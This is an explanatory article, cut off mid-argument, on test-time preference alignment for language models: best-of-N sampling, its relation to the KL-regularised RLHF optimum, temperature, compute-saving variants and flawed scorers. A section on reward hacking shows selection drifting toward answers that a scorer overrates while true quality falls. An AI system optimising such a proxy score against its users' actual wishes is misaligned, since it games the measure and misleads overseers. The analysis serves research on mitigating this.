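# Test-time scaling for preference alignment: best-of-N sampling, reward decomposition and their limits

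## Stated preferences, rewards and computation at the time of answering

Developers set most of a large language model's (LLM's) behavior before anyone uses it. Test-time preference alignment is a group of methods that adapt the model to one user's preferences by doing extra computation while it answers, without changing the model itself.

Suppose a user asks for enjoyable ways to study mathematics and adds that they dislike games, and the model suggests turning the exercises into a game. This answers the question, since many people enjoy learning that way, but it ignores the user's stated preference. *REAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces its method with this case. In the paper's version, the model answers several times, and one of the other answers suggests studying with other people. So the model could already produce a good answer, and the problem is getting it to return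 that one.

### Policies and log-probabilities

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token it knows. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until a special end token comes up. Seen this way, the model is a policy, written π: a probability distribution over the next token, and therefore over whole answers. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so people add logarithms instead:

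log π(y|x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09 and its log-probability is about −2.41. Each further token can only lower the total, so raw totals tend to favour short answers.

The policy depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Adding "I dislike games" to the prompt changes the model's distribution over answers, even though the weights stay the same. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can therefore compute the log-probability of the same finished answer with and without that sentence. Several test-time methods require little more than this comparison.

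### How post-training builds in a reward

Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text. Post-training is any change to the weights after that. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and continues with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score r(x,y) that accounts for those choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the choices like this:

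P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x,y₂) − r(x,y₁)))

A lead of one point means that people should pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the policy to maximise

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model, usually the model as it stood before this step. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The factor β sets how much a departure costs.

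This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. For example, suppose the reference model gives two possible answers to the mathematics question, the game and the study group, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1. The study group's probability rises to about 0.40 with β = 1, 0.65 with β = 0.5 and 0.93 with β = 0.25. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference model in this formula as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence that updates it. An answer with zero probability under the reference model therefore stays at zero however high its reward.

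*ETS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) samples directly from this distribution without changing the model's weights, estimating the reward factor by random sampling as the model writes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a common rule for steering single tokens that has the same form. The rule multiplies each token's probability by exp(w·r), where the weight w corresponds to 1/β.

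The formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

In the example with β = 0.5, the log-ratio term is about 0.59 for the study group and −0.41 for the game. The gap is exactly 1, the same as the original difference in reward. The leftover term depends only on the prompt, so it cannot change the order of two answers to the same question. Rafailov and colleagues used this fact to develop direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on human comparisons, with the log-ratio in place of a separate reward model.

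Test-time methods can define a reward from just two policies, as the log-ratio of their probabilities, and adding a preference to the prompt is enough to supply the second policy. REAR uses this to separate a question term from a preference term. This assumes that the policy is optimal for the log-ratio reward, and nobody has shown that a real model is optimal for such a simple reward. The ratio also matters because a reward based on a single model's log-probability is biased towards trivial text, according to the analysis in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026). The paper's proposed correction brings back a comparison between two policies.

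### Why one set of weights cannot suit everyone

RLHF and DPO normally pool everyone's comparisons into one reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows what can go wrong, using an example in which three equally large groups of users want a text summarised. The numbers are each group's reward for each summary length.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
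|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

DPO favours medium summaries even though they have the lowest average reward, because two of the three groups prefer medium to short, two of the three prefer medium to long, and the comparisons capture little of how strongly groups A and B feel. Optimising the average reward correctly would not help much either. The best single policy for this population gives short and long summaries equal probability, so group A would often get the short one, which it likes least.

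Other papers reach similar conclusions. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward cannot achieve alignment in a setting where the majority's preferences override the minority's. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) studies the ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction a method delivers. For RLHF and DPO, this ratio can be unbounded in the worst case, depending on how developers sample the pairs for comparison.

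People's preferences do differ this much. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers that expressed different values, such as religious or secular ones. They gave the same prompts to 21 models, whose English answers matched only 41% of the human preference scores. On average, sets of four sampled answers contained a traditional one just 15% of the time. When the researchers asked a model for four answers representing diverse values, that rose to 60%. The model could therefore already produce the missing answers, but ordinary sampling seldom drew them. This is encouraging for test-time methods, though drawing more samples from an unchanged prompt may only yield more answers like the first ones.

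Training a separate model for each user, the obvious alternative, would be expensive. It would also never be finished, because preferences shift with context and time, as Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Amulet*. Someone who dislikes games when studying may want to play one at a party.

### Stated and inferred preferences

The user in the example states what they dislike. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) calls such preferences explicit and reserves "implicit" for indirect signals that a system must first learn to interpret. A recommender that guesses preferences from past clicks uses implicit signals.

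*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a benchmark that covers both explicit and implicit preferences. In the explicit version, a user might say "I don't like jazz" and later ask what to do in New Orleans. The researchers wrote the questions so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference. In one implicit version, the user reveals the preference by accepting or rejecting options that the assistant offers. In the other, the user reveals it in one sentence of a conversation about something else. Implicit preferences can be much harder to follow. In the REAR experiments, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 67.0 out of 100 on explicit preferences and 12.0 on those mentioned in unrelated conversation.

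*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on preferences expressed in four ways, from a direct statement to hints spread over several sessions. The models still performed worse as the preference became less explicit and as the conversation grew longer. Test-time alignment mostly takes the stated preference as given and leaves inferring unstated preferences to other systems.

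Once a preference is in words, the method that needs the least extra computation is to put it in the prompt and let the model answer as usual. This preference prompt is the baseline for more elaborate methods, and the 67.0 above is a preference-prompt score. The strength of the baseline varies a lot. On restaurant questions in PrefEval, with ten turns of unrelated conversation after the preference, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the preference 7% of the time. Adding one sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's preferences raised that to 91%. But in the Amulet experiments, asking Llama-3.1-8B for a creative answer raised the average score only from 0.33 to 0.34, and asking for a concise one raised it from 0.38 to 0.42. Beating only a model without the preference in its prompt is therefore weak evidence for a method.

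### Spending more computation on an answer

Test-time scaling means using more computation per answer to try to get a better one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews its forms. The model can work longer on a single answer, produce several finished answers for a scorer to choose from, as in best-of-N sampling, or search through unfinished answers and drop weak ones early. "Scaling" refers to how quality changes with the amount of computation, and Hariri and colleagues note that quality need not keep rising.

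The approach took hold first in mathematics and programming because a program can often check the result there. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes verifiers that compare the final number with the known answer in mathematics and run unit tests in coding. When a user asks a new question, there is no known answer to compare against, but in mathematics a system can instead sample many solutions and choose the most common final answer.

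None of this applies to the person who dislikes games. Study advice can't be checked with a test, and counting votes fails because no two answers are alike. A good answer must also be both useful and free of games. The model's own confidence is a doubtful substitute even on tasks with right answers. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) found in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* that ranking answers by confidence alone breaks down on complex tasks, where uniformly high confidence is often a sign that the model never explored alternatives.

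Test-time scaling can improve results without a verifier. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) reports a gain of 35 percentage points on hard coding problems without one. The gains disappeared where the model gave correct answers almost no probability to begin with. The researchers could still measure progress on these problems against correct answers, whereas for preferences most of the difficulty is in choosing the scorer.

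### What "training-free" means

Many test-time methods leave the main model frozen but depend on a second model that has been trained. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* that reward-guided generation usually needs an already trained reward or value model, and that consulting it at every step is slow. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) replaces the reward model with a small draft model that reflects human preference, which is faster but still requires a second model. In the Amulet paper, Zhang, Bai and colleagues call this family of methods "assisted inference" and object that a trained helper, like a trained main model, goes out of date when the preference changes.

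A training-free method changes no weights and trains no extra model for the preference in question. The preference prompt qualifies, as do Amulet and REAR, which work from the main model's own probabilities. The boundary is a bit blurry because training-free methods still depend on earlier training. Best-of-N with an off-the-shelf, general-purpose reward model requires no training for the user who dislikes games, but the reward model itself had to be trained. The other methods rely on post-training too, because a model that had never learned to follow instructions would make little use of "I dislike games".

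### Who does the grading

Researchers also lack a check when they evaluate these methods, and most use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answers. In PrefEval, the judge answers four yes-or-no questions: whether the answer violates the preference, acknowledges it, invents a different one, and is helpful at all. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 200 of these evaluations by hand and found 5% wrong. The REAR experiments use GPT-4.1 as the judge for open-ended answers. The Amulet scores come from a reward model, with GPT-4o as a second evaluator.

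How far such grades can be trusted depends on whose judgments they are checked against. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), an LLM judge matched the majority of human annotators in 90% of comparisons, but the annotators were graduate students reading somebody else's profile. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), LLM judges comparing answers for different personas agreed with one another 78% of the time, a modest 0.39 after correction for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports one of the rarer tests against the users themselves. The judge approved 17% of the podcast episodes for listeners who did not think they fitted. Judges are also known to favour longer answers and answers in a particular position, as Hariri and colleagues note. A gain of a point or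 two on a judged benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a user would notice the difference.

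## Best-of-N sampling

A simple way to get the study group instead of the game is to let the model answer several times and keep the answer that suits the user best. Best-of-N sampling does this in three steps:

1. Draw N answers to the same prompt, independently of one another and at a fixed temperature, a setting that controls how random the draws are.
2. Score each answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the others.

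Developers can change N for each question and don't need access to the model's weights. We assume for now that the scorer is perfect, so a higher score always means a better answer for this user. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a flawed scorer, too large an N can make the answers worse.

The idea is older than chatbots. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) cites a 2005 paper by Charniak and Johnson, who reranked candidate parses of sentences. Papers on language models usually credit Stiennon and colleagues, who used human feedback to train a summarisation model in 2020, and WebGPT, OpenAI's 2021 system for answering questions using a web browser. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method as using the reward model to rerank answers rather than as a training objective.

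### How selection changes the probabilities

In the earlier example, the model suggests the game with probability 0.8 and the study group with probability 0.2. Best-of-N returns the game only if all N draws are the game, which happens with probability 0.8^N. This is 0.41 for N = 4 and 0.03 for N = 16, so the study group's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.59 and then to 0.97.

For any number of possible answers, let F(y) be the probability that a fresh answer scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two different answers have the same score, best-of-N returns y with probability

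π_N(y|x) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The first term is the chance that all N answers score no higher than y, and the second removes the cases in which they all score lower. Selection can therefore multiply an answer's probability by at most N.

A common summary is the win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats a single fresh sample from the same model, counting a tie as half a win. If scores never tie, the N candidates and the fresh sample are N + 1 independent draws, each equally likely to be the best. The fresh sample is the best with probability 1/(N+1), so the win rate is N/(N+1), or 94% for N = 16. Beirami and colleagues prove that ties can only lower this figure. In the two-answer example, best-of-16 has a win rate of 89%, and no N can raise it above 90%, because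 one fresh sample in five is also the study group and the chosen answer can then only tie.

A similar argument gives the KL divergence from the original model. Let u be the share of fresh answers that score below a given answer. For a fresh answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N·u^(N−1), and the average of ln u is −1/N. So

KL = average of ln(N·u^(N−1)) = ln N − (N−1)/N

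For N = 16, this is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Roughly speaking, a typical best-of-16 answer is e^1.84 ≈ 6.3 times as probable as under the original model.

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. In the two-answer example, the true value for N = 16 is 1.44 nats, and it cannot exceed ln 5 ≈ 1.61 for any N, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when N times the probability of the returned answer is well below 1. That should hold for a page of study advice, since any exact wording is rare, but it fails for "What is the capital of France?", where the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Comparisons that relied on the formula have therefore tended to overstate how far best-of-N moves a model.

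### Diminishing returns

The win rate doesn't measure how much better the chosen answer is. Measuring that requires an assumption about how scores vary, and the assumption in the last column is that the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution.

| N | Win rate | KL bound (nats) | Expected best score (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.03 |
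| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 99% | 3.62 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 3.24 |

Going from 4 answers to 16 adds 0.74 standard deviations to the expected best score, and adding another 0.74 takes 84 more answers. Returns diminish because the chance of a normal score exceeding the mean by t standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). The best of N answers tends to lie near the level that only one answer in N exceeds, and setting e^(−t²/2) equal to 1/N gives t ≈ √(2 ln N). This approximation is too high for small N (2.35 instead of 1.77 at N = 16), but its growth rate is right for large N. Doubling an already large gain therefore requires increasing N to roughly N⁴.

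Only the top of the distribution needs to be normal. *What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) proves that the expected best score then depends almost entirely on this upper tail, with an error that shrinks exponentially as N grows. With 16 draws, for example, the chance that none lands in the top fifth is about 3%. The paper also cites earlier measurements that support a normal upper tail for several pairs of language model and reward model.

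Whether sampling more than 16 responses is worthwhile depends on the measure. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue for the win rate, because people supply only comparisons and the numerical reward is somewhat artificial. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten does not change which response it picks. Best-of-16 is within six percentage points of the maximum win rate, while the expected score keeps rising slowly as N grows.

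Both measures can overstate the benefit of best-of-N sampling. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people sometimes choose the answer with the lower reward. If the standard deviation of the reward is one point, a person would prefer the best-of-16 answer to a fresh one only about 81% of the time, even though it scores higher 94% of the time.

### How close best-of-N comes to the KL-regularised optimum

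The RLHF optimum multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. When no single answer is very likely, best-of-N multiplies it by about N·u^(N−1), where u is the probability that a sampled answer has a lower reward. Best-of-N therefore depends on an answer's rank, not the size of its reward. With only two possible answers, a single number describes any shift in probability between them, so best-of-N matches the RLHF optimum for some β. In the mathematics example, best-of-4 matches it at β ≈ 0.57.

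With three possible answers, best-of-N and the optimal policy can differ. Beirami and colleagues consider a model that gives its worst, middle and best answers with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Suppose an answer's reward is its win rate against a fresh sample, and β is set so that the optimal policy has the same KL divergence as best-of-4, about 0.45 nats.

| | Worst | Middle | Best | Win rate |
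|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 50.0% |
| Best-of-4 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 71.7% |
| KL-regularised optimum | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 72.4% |

The optimum gives both the best and the worst answer more often than best-of-N does. Their win rates differ by less than one percentage point, so best-of-N loses very little here.

Theory gives a reason to expect best-of-N to closely match the optimum for long answers. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) considers N = exp(mδ) samples, where m is the answer's length and δ is the allowed KL divergence per token. It proves that the KL divergence between best-of-N and the optimum, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows. The proof assumes that the model draws each token independently of the earlier ones and that the reward is a sum over tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment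 with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to models in which each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text, with a reward that is a sum of local terms.

These results have three limitations. The guarantee applies per token, so the total difference over a long answer may not vanish. The required N also grows quickly with δ. A 300-token answer requires about 20 samples at δ = 0.01 and about ten trillion at δ = 0.1. Finally, whether a study plan avoids games depends on the whole plan, which a sum of local rewards may not capture.

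Balasundaram and Rameshwar also show that, for single draws with continuous scores, the two policies coincide exactly when the scores have an upper bound and their shortfalls below it follow an exponential distribution. There is no particular reason to expect real scores to meet these conditions, but small experiments suggest that the two policies are often close. For randomly generated models with more than 1,000 possible outputs, Yang and colleagues found a KL divergence of at most 0.01 between the two policies for every N up to 1,000.

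### Temperature and diversity

Best-of-N sampling can return a suitable answer only if at least one of the N sampled answers is suitable. If the draws are independent and each is suitable with probability p, this happens with probability 1 − (1−p)^N.

| p | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 97% | ~100% |
| 5% | 19% | 56% | 99% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 10% |

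If each sample succeeds with probability p, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p samples. In the experiment by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, asking for diverse answers raised the share of four-answer sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Sampling 16 answers without asking for diversity would have raised it to at most 48%, and less if some prompts almost never produce such an answer.

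The same applies to a stated preference. If adding "I dislike games" to the prompt raised the study group's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the chance that at least one of four samples includes it would rise from 59% to 97%. Best-of-N therefore works best when the prompt also states the preference.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites work by Brown and colleagues showing that, in mathematics and programming, the share of problems solved by at least one sample grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N. For a single problem with a fixed probability p that each sample is correct, the chance that at least one sample solves it would level off much sooner. One would expect slow, steady growth from a mixture of problems with very different values of p.

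Temperature changes p directly. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose one token decides between the game and the study group, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the study group's probability falls to 0.06, and the chance that at least one of four samples includes it is 22%. At T = 2, its probability rises to 0.33 and that chance is 80%. As T approaches zero, the model always picks its most likely token, so all N answers are the same and selecting among them has no effect.

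A high temperature also causes more mistakes at tokens where only one choice makes sense. Suppose an answer has 300 tokens, each with a 0.1% chance of a mistake at T = 1. At that rate, about 74% of answers contain no mistakes. At T = 2, the chance of a mistake rises to about 3% per token, and fewer than one answer in 10,000 contains no mistakes.

The best temperature therefore depends on N. If scores are normally distributed, the expected best score is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, where the multiple is 1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16. If a higher temperature lowers the mean by 0.3 and raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, best-of-4 gains 0.21 from the extra spread, which is less than the 0.3 it loses from the lower mean. Best-of-16 gains 0.35, so its expected best score rises slightly.

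In their paper on post-training, Li and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on rewards also makes its answers less diverse. Post-training that improves a model's single answers may therefore reduce how much the model gains from best-of-N.

### Saving computation

With enough hardware, N answers take about as long as one because the model can write them in parallel, but they use about N times the computation. One way to save is to abandon weak answers early. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, start from the fact that unfinished answers take up little memory at first, so a graphics processor (GPU) can begin far more of them than it could finish. Their method works as follows:

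1. Start as many answers as the GPU can hold at the beginning, possibly thousands.
2. When memory is about to run out, score the unfinished answers with the reward model.
3. Drop a fixed fraction of them, those with the lowest scores, and continue with the rest.
4. Repeat until the remaining answers are complete, then return the best one.

Speculative rejection works only if early scores predict final ones. In one example with 1,000 answers, the scores after 256 tokens correlated substantially with the final scores. An ideal cutoff at that point would have saved about 85% of the tokens without losing the best answer, though nobody can know the ideal cutoff in advance. With Llama-3-8B and one of the reward models, speculative rejection on a single GPU reached scores that ordinary best-of-N would have needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach.

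The answers improved less than their scores did. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from speculative rejection and best-of-3840 with answers from best-of-120. Averaged over three models, speculative rejection won 66% of the time and best-of-3840 won 63%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had post-training, the figures were 56% and 53%. Best-of-3840 would have won 97% of the time if the judge had always agreed with the scorer and there were no ties. Most of the extra sampling for Llama-3-8B-Instruct therefore raised the scores without making the answers noticeably better to the judge.

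Early rejection may also suit some preferences poorly. A study plan can look fine for 256 tokens and then end with a game.

Another way to save is to stop sampling once an answer is good enough. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as the Pandora's box problem from economics, in which every box costs something to open and holds a random prize. If the distribution of scores is known, the best rule is to stop as soon as a score reaches the threshold τ at which

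expected value of max(0, score − τ) = cost of one more answer

As an example, suppose we score each answer by its rank u and subtract 0.005 for each answer drawn. The threshold is then 0.9. The system draws 10 answers on average and returns one with an average rank of 0.95. Best-of-N needs N = 19 for the same average, so stopping early saves nearly half the draws. But stopping early also departs further from the original model, by 2.30 nats compared with 2.00 under the formulas of Beirami and colleagues.

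In practice the system has to estimate the distribution while it generates answers. Kalayci and colleagues matched the scores of ordinary best-of-N with 15–35% fewer answers on two datasets of chat prompts. *BEACON* (2025) uses a Bayesian version of the same idea, stopping sooner when the scores vary less.

Drawing answers one at a time makes the user wait, however. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, allow at most two batches. After the first, their method estimates how much a second batch of N answers would improve the best rank so far, u:

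expected improvement = N/(N+1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N+1)

If the best response so far is at quantile u of the reward distribution, a second batch of 16 is expected to raise that quantile by 0.051 when u is 0.9 and by only 0.003 when u is 0.98. The system draws the second batch only if the improvement is worth the extra computation and waiting time. It predicts both from how long the first batch took.

In simulations with four language models, three reward models and two sets of prompts, the rule matched best-of-40 with 10% less computation when waiting time was not counted. Knowing the true score distribution would have raised the saving to 25%, and drawing one answer at a time would have raised it to nearly 49%. When waiting time was counted, the rule reduced the combined total of computation and waiting by up to 28% on servers where larger batches took proportionally longer. It saved almost nothing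 where batch size did not affect the wait, because drawing all the answers at once was already close to the best choice.

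## When the scorer is wrong

With a perfect scorer, drawing more answers could only help. Real scorers make mistakes, and best-of-N tends to select for those mistakes, because an answer that the scorer overrates is more likely to get the highest score. The benefit of extra samples therefore depends heavily on the scorer.

### Scorers for one person's preference

General reward models are the easiest to get because developers have published many of them. But they are trained on many people's choices, so they may give little weight to a user's stated preference, such as "I dislike games", even when it is in the prompt.

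A language model can also act as the judge, even of its own answers, as in some of the REAR experiments. This needs no training for the preference in question. Developers can instead train a separate reward model for each user, but that takes a lot of data from that user.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, trained one scorer for all users. It is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, and it works as follows:

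1. Read the question, the candidate answers, about three of the user's past choices between answers, and any criteria the user has stated.
2. Write a short description of what this user wants in this situation, then a list of weighted criteria.
3. Score each answer against the criteria.
4. Repeat this several times and average the scores.
5. Do the same with the histories of a few similar users, and add their average score to the user's own.

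The similar users together count as much as the user does. The system finds them by sorting users into 50 clusters based on their written descriptions.

The researchers tested scorers on real people's choices between two answers, using data from 131 users of the website Chatbot Arena and 720 participants in the PRISM study. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. All the scorers below use the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

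| Scorer | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no information about the user | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Prompted judge with the user's past choices | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| One ordinary reward model trained on all users | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one judgment | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 judgments plus 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 8 similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

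Personalising a scorer doesn't always improve it. Three earlier personalised reward models scored between 57% and 58% on both datasets, well below the ordinary reward model. Drawing on similar users helped P-GenRM only a little. Averaging 32 judgments without similar users gave 75.6% and 67.7%, within the margin of error of the best result, and raising the number of similar users from 8 to 16 erased the gain from averaging. The user's own history mattered more, as accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 59.8% with one past choice instead of three.

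The evidence on new users is thin. P-GenRM ranked answers from six models to questions from people it had not seen in training. Its correlation with a reference ranking averaged 0.638 across three categories, compared with 0.619 for a judge almost 30 times its size. With only six models to rank, the smallest possible change in one category's correlation would account for that whole lead. The reference ranking itself came from LLM judges.

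Telling a judge model what a user prefers improves its accuracy only slightly. When Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each user's stated requirements for style, its accuracy on a sample of PRISM rose from 62.4% to 64.2%. Some of the remaining errors probably arose because users chose inconsistently.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means choosing answers that score high but are worse by the true standard. Suppose 79% of the model's answers to the mathematics question suggest a game, 20% suggest a study group, and 1% suggest a quiz contest and state that it is not a game. The scorer gives the game answers 0 points, the study group answers 1 and the quiz contest answers 1.2, but the user wants only the study group.

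Best-of-N returns the study group if the sample contains at least one study group and no quiz, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.79^N.

| N | Average score | Chance of a suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.62 | 57% |
| 14 | 0.99 | 83% |
| 100 | 1.13 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1.20 | below 0.1% |

The score keeps rising, so anyone watching only the score would see steady progress. The scorer is badly wrong about just one answer in a hundred, but at N = 1,000 the user almost always gets one of those answers. It makes no difference how far such an answer outscores the rest, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores.

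### Scorer error and coverage

Huang and colleagues ask how much reward any selection method must lose because of a wrong scorer. Their answer depends on two quantities. The squared error ε² is the average of (score − true reward)² over fresh answers from the model. Coverage compares the model π_ref with an ideal policy π*:

C* = average of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over answers drawn from π*

If a share p of the model's output is good answers, and the ideal policy returns only those answers in the same relative proportions, then C* = 1/p. A low C* therefore means good coverage. In the quiz example, C* is 5 and ε² is 0.01 × 1.2², or about 0.014.

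The paper proves that for any selection method, and any C* from 16 up to the largest value the model allows, there is a case in which the expected reward falls short of the ideal by at least

¼ · √(C* · ε²)

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the scorer is typically off by 0.1, so ε² = 0.01. If 1% of the model's answers are good, C* is 100 and the bound is 0.25. If 5% are good, the bound falls to 0.11. Drawing more samples cannot lower this bound, but a preference prompt that makes good answers more common can. The bound describes the worst case, and some errors do no harm. For example, a scorer that overrates every answer by 0.3 has a squared error of 0.09 but still picks the best one.

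Best-of-N can do worse than this bound requires. It multiplies any answer's probability by at most N, so the average squared error among the answers it returns can be as large as N·ε². Huang and colleagues combine this with the risk of drawing too few answers:

lost reward ≲ R_max · C* · log(R_max/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

Here R_max is the highest possible reward, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". As N grows, the risk of missing the good answers shrinks, but the damage from scorer errors increases. Up to logarithmic factors, the two balance when N is around (R_max·C*/ε)^(2/3), and beyond that point the guarantee gets worse. The paper constructs cases in which best-of-N loses this much. Developers rarely know C* or ε for a particular prompt, so they usually can't calculate where the guarantee starts to get worse.

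Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N's guarantee improves more slowly than the scorer does. If the scorer's typical error shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the lower bound on the loss shrinks by the same factor, but the loss that best-of-N can guarantee shrinks only by a factor of about 100.

Best-of-N does better when the true reward is yes or no. The ideal policy then raises the probability of every good answer by the same factor, and best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches the lower bound up to constant and logarithmic factors. A preference like "no games" is nearly yes or no, but answers can satisfy "as concise as possible" to different degrees.

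### Pessimistic selection

To avoid the decline at large N, Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious method, which they call inference-time pessimism:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight max(0, (score − λ)/β), with λ set so that the average weight is 1.
3. Go through N fresh answers one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return one more fresh answer.

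The weight is the factor by which an answer's probability rises. In the quiz example with β = 0.1, λ is 0.53, and the weights are 4.7 for the study group and 6.7 for the quiz. For large N, the method returns the study group 93% of the time and the quiz 7% of the time. More samples don't change these figures, because β limits the weights. Lowering β to 0.01 reduces the study group's share to 76%.

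The weights rise linearly with the score, whereas in the RLHF optimum they rise exponentially. This is because the KL penalty is replaced with one based on the χ² divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily. With β = √(ε²/C*), Huang and colleagues prove that the loss is at most a constant times √(C*·ε²), which matches the lower bound. Once N is large enough, adding samples never weakens this guarantee. But setting β this way requires the same two unknown quantities, ε² and C*.

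In the experiments, the benefit of pessimism depended on the quality of the reward model, and the method looks most useful when that model is poor. The researchers had a small model, Phi-3-Mini, answer school mathematics questions with a budget of 8,192 samples per question. With the smallest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, the gains were 13.1% for best-of-N and 12.4% for the pessimistic method, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison favoured the pessimistic method, because the researchers used its best β but did not tune N for best-of-N.

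### The reply based on win rate

Sriraman and Block dispute the conclusion that best-of-N is suboptimal. They measure success by the win rate against a fresh answer, and the scorer's error by ε_pw, the share of pairs of fresh answers on which the scorer and the true standard disagree. A pair counts as half a disagreement if it is a tie under only one of them. Like best-of-N, and unlike the squared error, ε_pw depends only on the order of the scores.

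Part of their argument gives a simple guarantee. Without ties, the returned answer beats a fresh one N/(N+1) of the time according to the scorer. Since best-of-N multiplies any answer's probability by at most N, the true win rate can be lower by at most N·ε_pw:

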